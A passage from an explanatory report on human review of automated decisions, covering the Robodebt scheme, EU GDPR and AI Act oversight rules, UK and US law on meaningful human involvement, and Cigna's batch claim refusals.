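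Later warnings came from people who saw the cases. Staff drafted a brief on the pilots for Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, but a manager decided not to send it, and the Commission could not establish whether she learned the pilots' results another way. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors in early 2016 that the process did not collect the information needed to investigate a mismatch properly. She wrote to Campbell in January 2017, and the Commission found that Campbell did not engage with her concerns.

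That month, after newspapers had published many stories about false debts, the Commonwealth Ombudsman began to investigate. Social Services withheld the 2014 legal advice until the Ombudsman pressed for it, then supplied it but falsely explained that Human Services had since adjusted the scheme. The Ombudsman reported in April that the system calculated debts accurately from the information available to it. The arithmetic was accurate, but that information could not show what people had earned each fortnight. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

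The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Mark Withnell of Human Services, who intentionally misled Social Services staff in 2015, and Serena Wilson of Social Services, who intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission did not have enough admissible evidence to refer either of them to prosecutors. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it, including Campbell and Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet.

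### What happened to the tribunal's rulings

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. On 8 March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that an average of yearly pay could not prove a debt. He directed Human Services to recalculate the debt from fortnightly pay records, which it had the legal power to obtain. A department lawyer found no grounds for an appeal. *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reported that Elizabeth Bundy, the official in charge of welfare appeals, admitted she had never read the ruling. The department corrected the debts of people who won but continued to average other people's pay.

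Beach noted that Carney's ruling was one of many that rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. Appealing was hard because the notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt. But a single successful appeal can reveal a faulty rule, even if it cannot show how often the rule does harm. Carney's reasoning applied to every debt that rested only on an average, and the department could have used its records to find the others.

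Few people outside the two departments could learn of these rulings. The tribunal held first-tier hearings in private and did not publish the decisions, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* explains. A government appeal to the second tier would have made the dispute public, but Social Services dropped one in 2018. Human Services also did not tell other tribunal members about the adverse rulings. It then felt free to reject the reasoning in those rulings, partly because members did not all agree.

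A few officials asked whether the scheme was lawful. In 2018 Social Services commissioned advice from the law firm Clayton Utz, which concluded in a draft that the law did not permit this use of averaging. The department paid the bill but never had the advice finalised. Renée Leon, who had succeeded Campbell at Human Services, said she asked her chief lawyer more than once whether the scheme was lawful and that the lawyer assured her it was.

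Two women went to the Federal Court in 2019. Human Services recalculated the first woman's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. But the litigation led the department to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September that an average alone could not prove a debt. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November, 32 months after Carney's ruling. Justice Murphy approved the first class-action settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) and said that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal or appealing to a court.

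### Who removed the officers

A decision, a target and neglect all played a part in removing review here. The planners set out to reduce human involvement and, if possible, end it. They left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that recipients would have to reply online. But Cabinet never knowingly approved averages as sufficient proof, because the proposal hid their use. The Commission found that Morrison knew the scheme involved averaging and failed to ask why it apparently no longer needed new legislation.

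The budget made it very hard to keep the officers. The plan covered 866,857 mismatches from three tax years, which would have taken about 43 years to process at the old rate of 20,000 a year. By the end of 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week. The forecast also assumed that the remaining files held large unclaimed debts, although officers had already reviewed the most suspicious ones. Any manager who restored the old enquiries would have had to give up most of the promised savings.

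Officials also neglected some checks that might have stopped the scheme, and by 2017 they were actively avoiding others. They launched the online system without properly evaluating the pilots or testing the screens on users. By January 2017, Human Services had obtained no legal advice on this use of averaging. Its acting head asked for some that month, but the Commission found that Campbell had staff stop work on the request.

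In 2017, the minister for Human Services, Alan Tudge, added a manual step before the system could average anyone's pay, but this did not restore the old enquiry. In the three financial years from 2017–18, the department still used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of debt calculations.

### Refunds, settlements and reforms

In 2020 the government agreed to refund the money and cancel the unpaid debts. The scheme had taken about A$751 million from some 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the scheme pursued them, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

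The 2021 settlement added about A$112 million in compensation. The Royal Commission later uncovered documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility. Two members of the class action used these documents to challenge the settlement. In June 2026 Beach set aside the settlement's approval and approved a further payment of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. About 116,000 people had registered. Those who had paid more than they owed can take a fixed A$1,750 without evidence or seek a larger sum through an individual assessment. The last payments should arrive by the end of July 2028. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

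The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme proposed a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions and a body to audit automated systems for fairness and technical faults. Under the framework, agencies would have to explain automated decisions in plain language, offer a clear route to review and open their rules to independent experts. The government accepted 56 recommendations in November 2023, some only in principle, according to Services Australia, which replaced Human Services. But the commission had asked the government only to "consider" the framework and the audit body, so accepting those recommendations did not commit it to creating either.

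Other reforms have gone further. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported that the government had carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman. The budget recommendations included attaching any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the previous tribunal in October 2024. The Administrative Review Council, which the Royal Commission wanted to revive, has published a *Social Security Issues Paper*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman now publishes *Learning from merits review*, which gives guidance on learning from tribunal decisions.

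The Royal Commission also recommended publishing important first-tier welfare rulings and bringing them to senior officials' attention, which would make a ruling like Carney's harder for officials to miss. But none of the recommendations sets a limit on lost appeals beyond which a scheme should pause, unlike a factory's switching rules, which set one for failed batches.

### Simple automation and learned models

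Robodebt was simple automation that applied fixed rules to tax and benefit records. The Commission described it as unable to depart from those rules, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Lawyers could identify its main fault by reading the proposal. A learned model, which derives patterns from past cases, may have faults that nobody can find that way. One successful appeal against such a model might also reveal much less, because the department could not simply search its records for everyone affected by the same faulty rule.

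A learned model might estimate fortnightly income better than an average does, for example by recognising seasonal work. Its result would still be an estimate, while the law requires the actual amount a person earned. If the agency trained the model on the debts that Robodebt raised, it would learn to predict that people who do not reply usually owe money.

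## European Union law: the GDPR and the AI Act

Australia's Royal Commission wanted a general legal framework for automated government decisions, and two European Union laws cover much of what it wanted regulated. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts important decisions about people that are made without human involvement. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires that people can effectively oversee AI systems used for sensitive purposes, though its oversight rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Neither law mentions override rates, so the manager of the benefits office would have to work out from more general rules whether a low rate justifies cutting review.

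### Article 22: decisions without a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refusal of housing support has legal effects. The law's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The article covers any software, not just AI, so it would have applied to an averaging program like Robodebt's.

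An organisation may still leave such a decision to software if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, express their own view and contest the decision. A law that authorises the automation must itself contain suitable safeguards.

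The benefits office would normally need a law that allows fully automated decisions, because a claim for housing support is not a contract and someone who needs the money for rent can hardly refuse consent freely. Germany has such a law in its social code. An authority may issue a fully automated decision if nothing in the case calls for an official to handle it, but it must consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated procedure would miss.

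The right to human intervention is a weaker protection than having a clerk approve each decision, because it applies only after the software has decided and only if the person objects. A claimant who does not understand the decision letter, or never receives it, gets no human review.

Moving from approval to monitoring therefore changes the office's legal position as well as its staffing. Article 22 does not restrict the office as long as clerks properly decide each claim. Once letters go out by default, nobody has considered most of the claims, and the supervisor's hold button is unlikely to change that. The office then needs one of Article 22's exceptions.

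In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Review has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement was little more than symbolic.

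### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan on the basis of her score, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The company described its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in case C-634/21 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always leads to a refusal. The judges wanted to close a gap in which the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency could avoid explaining it by saying that it had decided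 nothing. They also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody has objected.

An organisation therefore cannot avoid Article 22 just by placing a person between the score and the outcome. The judgment concerned only a score that one company sent to another, and the Court did not define "strongly" or examine how carefully any bank employee had read a file. But the Court's reasoning also fits an office whose clerks refuse nearly every claim that their own model marks for refusal.

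This makes a low override rate risky to rely on. To show that the clerks' review is unnecessary, the manager might report that they change only 2% of proposals. A claimant's lawyer could use the same figure to argue that the clerks had drawn strongly on the model, and that the office had been making automated decisions without legal authority.

The lawyer's argument has the same weakness as the manager's, because careful clerks with a good model also change few proposals. The GDPR requires the office to be able to demonstrate compliance, and for that it would need better records, such as how long clerks spend on a file, which documents they open and what share of planted errors they catch.

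### Proposals to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would have replaced the right in Article 22 with a list of conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions. It would also have allowed an organisation to treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) criticised the proposal for moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

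In the Council of the EU, the member states' governments resisted the first change. Their first compromise appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 unchanged, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's explanatory note of 17 April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that the second compromise kept the prohibition and its limited exemptions. That compromise moved the point about contracts into the preamble.

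The governments agreed their position on the whole package on 21 October 2026. Negotiations on the final text cannot start until the European Parliament adopts its own position, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. None of the proposed changes to Article 22 is law yet.

The point about contracts would matter most to lenders and insurers. Under the 2018 guidelines, "necessary" has a narrow meaning, and an organisation should consider whether a less intrusive method would work. If having staff available to make decisions no longer counted against automation, a lender could more easily stop approving each application by hand and offer review only to applicants who ask for it. The benefits office would gain nothing, because its decisions do not depend on a contract.

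### Which systems are high-risk

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. Some are products, or safety components of products, that an outside body must already certify under EU safety law. Others appear on a list of sensitive uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A provider can claim an exemption for a listed system by arguing that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares a file for someone else to assess. Systems that profile people can never be exempted this way.

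Applied to the systems in earlier cases, the rules would work roughly as follows:

| System | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| The benefits office's model | High-risk, because a public authority uses it to decide who receives essential support |
| A tool that ranks job applicants | High-risk, because recruitment is on the list |
| Breast-screening AI | Generally high-risk, as a medical device that needs outside certification |
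| A driverless car | Mostly left to the law on vehicle approval |
| A coding agent | Not high-risk in ordinary software work |
| A system used only for military targeting | Outside the Act |
| Robodebt's averaging | Probably not "AI", because people wrote all the rules |

The last row shows a gap in the AI Act. Fixed rules can harm as many people as a learned model can, but an agency that uses them would have to look to the GDPR and national law for its duties to provide human review.

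### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 is mainly a duty on providers, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as accuracy. The article lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

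| Point | What overseers must be able to do | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The supervisor knows that the model is less accurate for people with short tax records |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Training shows clerks real refusals that they approved despite contrary evidence |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The screen shows which income figures led to the refusal |
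| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A clerk can turn a refusal into an award |
| (e) | Intervene in the system or stop it safely | The supervisor can halt the model, and waiting claims go to clerks |

Point (d) goes further than what Chiodo and colleagues call trivial monitoring, in which a clerk can only release or block a refusal.

Nothing on the list requires a person to approve every decision. Oversight measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider might recommend that a clerk sign each refusal in one use, and that a supervisor monitor the system through alarms and regular audits in another.

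The same rule makes it hard to argue that a good record reduces the need for oversight overall. When clerks stop approving refusals, the model becomes more autonomous, and oversight has to match the model's autonomy, among other things. An office that removes the clerks' approval would therefore have to consider what should replace it.

The AI Act requires case-by-case review for remote biometric identification, which is identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities where this rule would be disproportionate, so some of the most likely users may not have to follow it.

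As with two clerks reading the same file, the second person adds little protection if the same close lookalikes fool both of them.

### Deployers, logs and monitoring after sale

The deployer is responsible for most of the daily oversight. Under Article 26, it must follow the provider's instructions for using the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. It must also monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

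"Support" could reasonably include enough time to read a file, but the Act sets no minimum. An office could appoint trained clerks with full authority to override the model and still give them one minute per claim. A regulator would then have to argue from the general wording that one minute was too little.

High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short to trace a rare error. In the earlier example, the model merged two people's records once in 1,000 cases, and a colleague read 300 random decisions a month. He would have about a one-in-six chance of finding no merged record among the 1,800 decisions he read in the first six months (0.999¹⁸⁰⁰). By the time he found one, the office might have deleted the logs that would identify the first families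 affected.

The AI Act also requires little information about reviewers in the logs. Logs for remote biometric identification must include the identity of the people who verified the results. The Act has no similar rule for other systems, and it does not expressly require anyone to log overrides, the time spent on each case or the share of errors that reviewers catch.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Vara monitors its breast-screening software for a similar purpose. But a company that sells a benefits model cannot tell from its own data whether a refused family was entitled to support. It relies on the benefits office for that information, and an office that has stopped reviewing claims and never audits them will have little to send.

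### New dates and missing standards

Most of these duties were due to apply to the listed uses on 2 August 2026. An amendment separate from the proposed GDPR changes moved that date to 2 December 2027, and the date for high-risk AI in products to 2 August 2028. The Council had asked for these dates in its negotiating position (CADE, *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules*) and gave its final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Act as adopted in 2024 set a deadline of August 2030 for systems already in use by public authorities.

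One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on several of the Act's requirements, including human oversight. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, the standard meant to cover logging, transparency and human oversight was still unfinished. The Commission then missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

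The Commission must also develop guidelines on applying the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. Without standards or guidelines, a provider must decide from the Act's general wording alone how often an overseer should look at a screen or how to make overseers aware of automation bias. Baum and Laux doubt that thresholds will be easy to set, because there is no objective measure of "safe enough" and the effectiveness of oversight depends on the combination of technology, person and setting.

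### Whether required oversight protects people

Baum and Laux argue that well-designed monitoring under Article 14 of the AI Act may protect people better than the formal approver that Article 22 of the GDPR seems to call for. As Article 22 is worded, an organisation can comply by having a person take part in the decision, even if that person approves it by reflex, whereas Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to oversee the system effectively.

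In the benefits office, clerks with one minute per file caught 20 of the model's 200 monthly errors. Suppose 100 of the 200 came from counting back payments as regular income. A colleague who discovered this in an audit and had the model corrected would prevent 100 errors in every later month, which would help future claimants more than the work of all the clerks together. Families who had already been wrongly refused would still have to wait for the office to reopen their claims.

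But the two articles differ less in practice than on paper, because the 2018 guidelines and the SCHUFA judgment make it hard to comply with Article 22 by having someone sign decisions without considering them. Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't give a claimant the right to have a person look at her case. The Act leaves the GDPR in force, so an organisation has to comply with both. If the office replaced its hurried clerks with excellent audits, it might make fewer mistakes and still break Article 22, unless a national law authorised automated refusals.

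Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, has a more basic objection. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight, and argued that people are largely unable to do what these policies expect of them. In his view, the policies then do harm by making flawed systems seem acceptable to use and by letting agencies and suppliers blame the clerk who missed the error. Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review that case before the agency went ahead.

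Anthropic's tester study and the staff-handled Robodebt cases support much of this. But the call screeners in Allegheny County resisted many wrong scores, so the evidence does not show that people can never oversee such systems. This variation is a good reason to test oversight in each setting, as Green proposes. The AI Act does not require this. For most of the listed uses, providers assess their own compliance, and no outside body has to see evidence that overseers catch errors.

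In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier point out that the Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the bias also depends on how the deployer organises the work. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it does not set the clerks' daily targets. They also question whether the law should require awareness of the bias rather than regulate the bias itself.

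Wu and colleagues' survey of developers suggests that being aware of a risk does not reliably change what people do. The clause is also hard to enforce. To show that a clerk was biased, a regulator would have to establish that the refusal was wrong and that she gave too much weight to the model rather than, for example, misreading a payslip. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers should be responsible for the results. Such a standard could require tests with planted errors, which measure how many errors reviewers catch, regardless of why they miss the others.

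### False assumptions about overseers

In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, published a paper on these problems, *TechDispatch #2/2025*. It lists common beliefs about human oversight that often turn out to be false, but does not interpret the law. These include the beliefs that a system will hand unusual cases to a person, that reviewers are free to disagree with the system, and that people can make up for a defective algorithm.

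One of its examples comes from Polish job centres, which between 2014 and 2019 used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the result, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, reported that advisers changed fewer than one classification in a hundred. Since advisers had so many reasons not to intervene, the low override rate is poor evidence that the algorithm was accurate.

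The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024). The overseer needs a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. The AI Act covers the first three reasonably well through Article 14 and the requirement that overseers have authority. It has no direct equivalent of the fourth, which depends heavily on what the employer rewards.

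An experiment by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which the EDPS describes, shows why this condition matters. It involved 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending and two AI systems, only one of which was designed to reduce bias. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A clerk whose manager counts files per hour may likewise have little reason to use the powers the Act requires.

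The EDPS also proposes a "presumption of automation by default". Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it made the decisions on its own and apply effective oversight. This resembles the reasoning in SCHUFA, but the deployer would apply it to itself, before a claimant has to go to court.

### Cutting review because few decisions change

Suppose the benefits office operates in the EU, and its manager wants to cut review from five minutes per file to one because clerks change only 2% of the proposals. The GDPR has no exception for systems that reviewers seldom correct, or even for highly accurate ones. If clerks cannot consider the relevant information in one minute, their decisions probably count as automated under the GDPR, which would make the cut unlawful unless a national law allows automated refusals with suitable safeguards.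 If there is such a law, the office may be able to drop the clerks' review altogether, whatever the override rate.

Once the AI Act's duties apply, the office will also have to follow the provider's instructions, which may require a caseworker to examine every proposed refusal. If they instead allow automatic refusals under a supervisor, the AI Act will not prevent the office from using that arrangement. Providers may want to advertise savings in staff, so their instructions will not necessarily be strict. An office that goes far beyond the instructions, for instance by letting a tool sold as an aid to caseworkers issue refusals alone, risks taking on the provider's legal duties.

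The office should also have to put the change in writing. The GDPR requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing of personal data, and the 2018 guidelines advise organisations to record in that assessment how far people take part in a decision and at what stage. The office must review the assessment when the risk changes. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, public bodies must also assess the effects of most listed high-risk systems on fundamental rights before first using them. The office must describe in this second assessment how it will carry out human oversight, send the results to the authority that enforces the Act, and update the assessment when the description is out of date.

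In most cases, nobody outside the office has to approve the cut in human review. The office's data protection officer advises on the GDPR assessment but cannot veto the plan. The office must consult the data protection authority beforehand only if its own assessment finds a high risk that it cannot reduce. A manager who believes that a 2% override rate proves the model safe may write an assessment that finds no such risk. By contrast, Waymo in California and breast-screening programmes in Germany cannot make such a cut on their own judgement.

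These duties also depend on someone noticing that review has changed. If clerks have less time per file only because a post stays empty, nobody may think to reopen an assessment that still describes five clerks spending five minutes on each file. The office could avoid this by writing the minimum time per file and the lowest acceptable catch rate into the assessment and checking both every month.

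Neither law contains a restoring rule like the ones factories use. The closest is the AI Act's duty to suspend a system that presents a risk, but that duty does not specify how many wrong refusals require suspension. It also does not require the office to keep enough trained clerks to decide the claims while the model is off.

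## British and American rules on meaningful human involvement

Britain kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the European Union, but Parliament has since rewritten the part on automated decisions. Since 5 February 2026, most organisations in the UK may let software make important decisions about people, as long as they offer certain safeguards. The United States has no general law on the subject. Its rules depend on the state and the type of decision, such as one about a loan, a job or a medical bill.

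### What the UK Act changed

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define that phrase. It only requires anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict something about a person.

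If a solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the organisation must tell the person about it and let her make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. In most cases, the decision no longer has to fall within one of Article 22's narrow exceptions. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

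This removes the main legal obstacle to a British benefits office deciding claims without clerks. The office would previously have needed a law that authorised automated refusals. Now it can rely on its ordinary public task, provided it gives refused claimants the four safeguards.

A stricter rule applies if a decision relies even partly on sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. To automate such a decision, the office needs either the claimant's explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a law or contract that calls for the decision. For example, a claimant might send medical evidence to get help with the rent on an extra bedroom for an overnight carer. The office might still need a clerk to decide her claim, even if it automates ordinary ones.

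Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that the change removes people's existing right for every decision that does not use sensitive data. The charity's concern was reasonable because the new safeguards, like Robodebt's letters, depend on people replying.

The Act sets a much weaker test of human involvement for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A supervisor with a working hold button has that opportunity even if she never looks at the screen. With the same dashboard, a decision could therefore fall outside the rules at an intelligence agency but within them at a benefits office.

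With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations specifying that certain kinds of cases do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. The Act does not require ministers to first test whether reviewers catch errors in those cases.

### What the regulator expects

The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should assess the decision while she can still affect it, and have the discretion and authority to change it. She should also understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and take into account the data behind the decision. She should do this for every decision. Spot checks are not sufficient, because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as meaningful involvement either. The organisation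 should record how the reviewer was involved.

On this reading, monitoring a system does not provide meaningful human involvement in every decision it makes. If the supervisor at the dashboard opens 50 of the day's 500 letters and considers them properly before they go out, the other 450 are still automated. A colleague who reads last week's refusals is too late to be involved in any of those decisions. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes "human involvement", which happens while the organisation is making the decision, from "human intervention", a review that the claimant can ask for afterwards.

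The draft may leave a gap for simple automation. It says that a system is not making its own decision if it only applies a rule that people have already set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. An agency running a scheme like Robodebt might argue that its software merely applied a formula. The ICO could answer that estimating someone's income and claiming a debt involves evaluating that person, unlike accepting a bank card, but the draft does not settle the point.

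The new safeguards also stop applying once a reviewer's involvement is meaningful, even where AI materially influenced the outcome, as Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*. A claimant refused by software can insist on a human review under Article 22C, but a claimant refused by a clerk who considered the model's advice cannot. Organisations therefore have a reason to overstate their reviewers' role, as many employers did when they described their hiring tools to the ICO. That incentive may be weaker than before, because an organisation that admits a decision is automated now usually has to provide safeguards, whereas it used to have to find an exception to a prohibition.

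Huq discusses an older duty that applies to public authorities whether or not they use AI. Under the Tameside principle, named after a 1976 House of Lords case, a decision-maker must take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer the question before her. A clerk who refuses a claim based only on a model's output, when one telephone call would have settled the matter, may have failed in that duty. However, judges give authorities wide discretion over how much to investigate, and the claimant has to bring the case.

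The ICO's consultation on its draft guidance on automated decision-making, including profiling, ran until 29 May (Digital Policy Alert, *Information Commissioner's Office opened consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling*). The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), published with the draft, refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected final guidance before the end of 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described this work as "forthcoming".

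None of the five criteria covers how often reviewers agree with the system. But according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted organisations to flag reviewers who both routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output, because the law may treat their decisions as solely automated.

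### The parliamentary committee's report

On 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* after an inquiry with more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes its finding that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee said reviewers should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output.

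Few reviewers could be sure of meeting that standard, given how many doctors in the heart-sound experiment deferred to the AI. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that a reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on her judgement in the time available.

The committee asked for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* that, under the committee's proposals, high-risk systems would need approval before anyone could provide or deploy them, and organisations would have to disclose when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people. Prior approval would make the biggest difference to the benefits office, whose manager can now replace the clerks without asking anyone outside. The government had two months to reply. According to Privacy International's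 *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline passed with no commitments, so the committee's report has not changed the law.

### American rules by state and sector

American law mostly regulates the decision rather than the automation. A lender that refuses credit must give its main reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision. Private health plans in the Medicare Advantage programme must consider each patient's circumstances, and a suitable health professional must review any refusal made on medical grounds. A few states have added rules that cover automated decisions in general.

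California's rules are the most detailed. The state's privacy agency finished its regulations on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements for those decisions. Significant decisions include those on lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A business must give notice before using the technology, explain it on request and let people opt out, although in some cases it can avoid the opt-out by offering an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

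The regulations apply only where technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. As in Britain, a decision that is adequately reviewed therefore falls outside the rules. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially helped people to decide, but the agency dropped this in 2025. The underlying privacy law covers only businesses, so a large private landlord that scores tenants would have to comply, but a public benefits office would not.

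Colorado's AI Act of 2024 instead covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, so adding a reviewer would not have removed a company's duties. People refused by such a system could have appealed, with human review if technically feasible. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower law, SB 26-189, due to apply from 1 January 2027. Colorado apparently has no general duties of this kind in force yet.

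State laws of this type also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the order criticised Colorado's law by name. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the prospect of a lawsuit may discourage other states from passing similar laws.

The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers the federal government's own AI systems, on 3 April 2025. It classes AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees the decision. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them, and provide suitable human oversight and a way to appeal. They had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place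 or stop using the systems, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement. The memorandum does not cover a city's benefits office, and a person refused by a federal agency cannot sue to enforce it.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

A rule that requires a qualified person to be involved can still result in very little review, as an example from American health insurance shows. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, by Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong (ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, March 2023), reported that Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, used a system called PXDX to compare each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures the company accepted for it. When the two did not match, company doctors signed the refusals, often in batches. Internal records showed that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors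 refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

The doctors could have studied very few of the 300,000 claims carefully if they averaged 1.2 seconds on each. That average amounts to about 100 hours for all the claims combined. If the doctors had used all of that time to study claims for two minutes each, they would have reached only 3,000, or 1%, and had no time for the other 99%.

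Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PXDX was a simple sorting tool that sped up payment for common, fairly cheap tests, and that nobody went without care because of the review, which happened after treatment. These points are relevant to how much harm the refusals did, but they do not show that a doctor considered each claim. Patients may also be billed for tests their insurer refuses to pay for.

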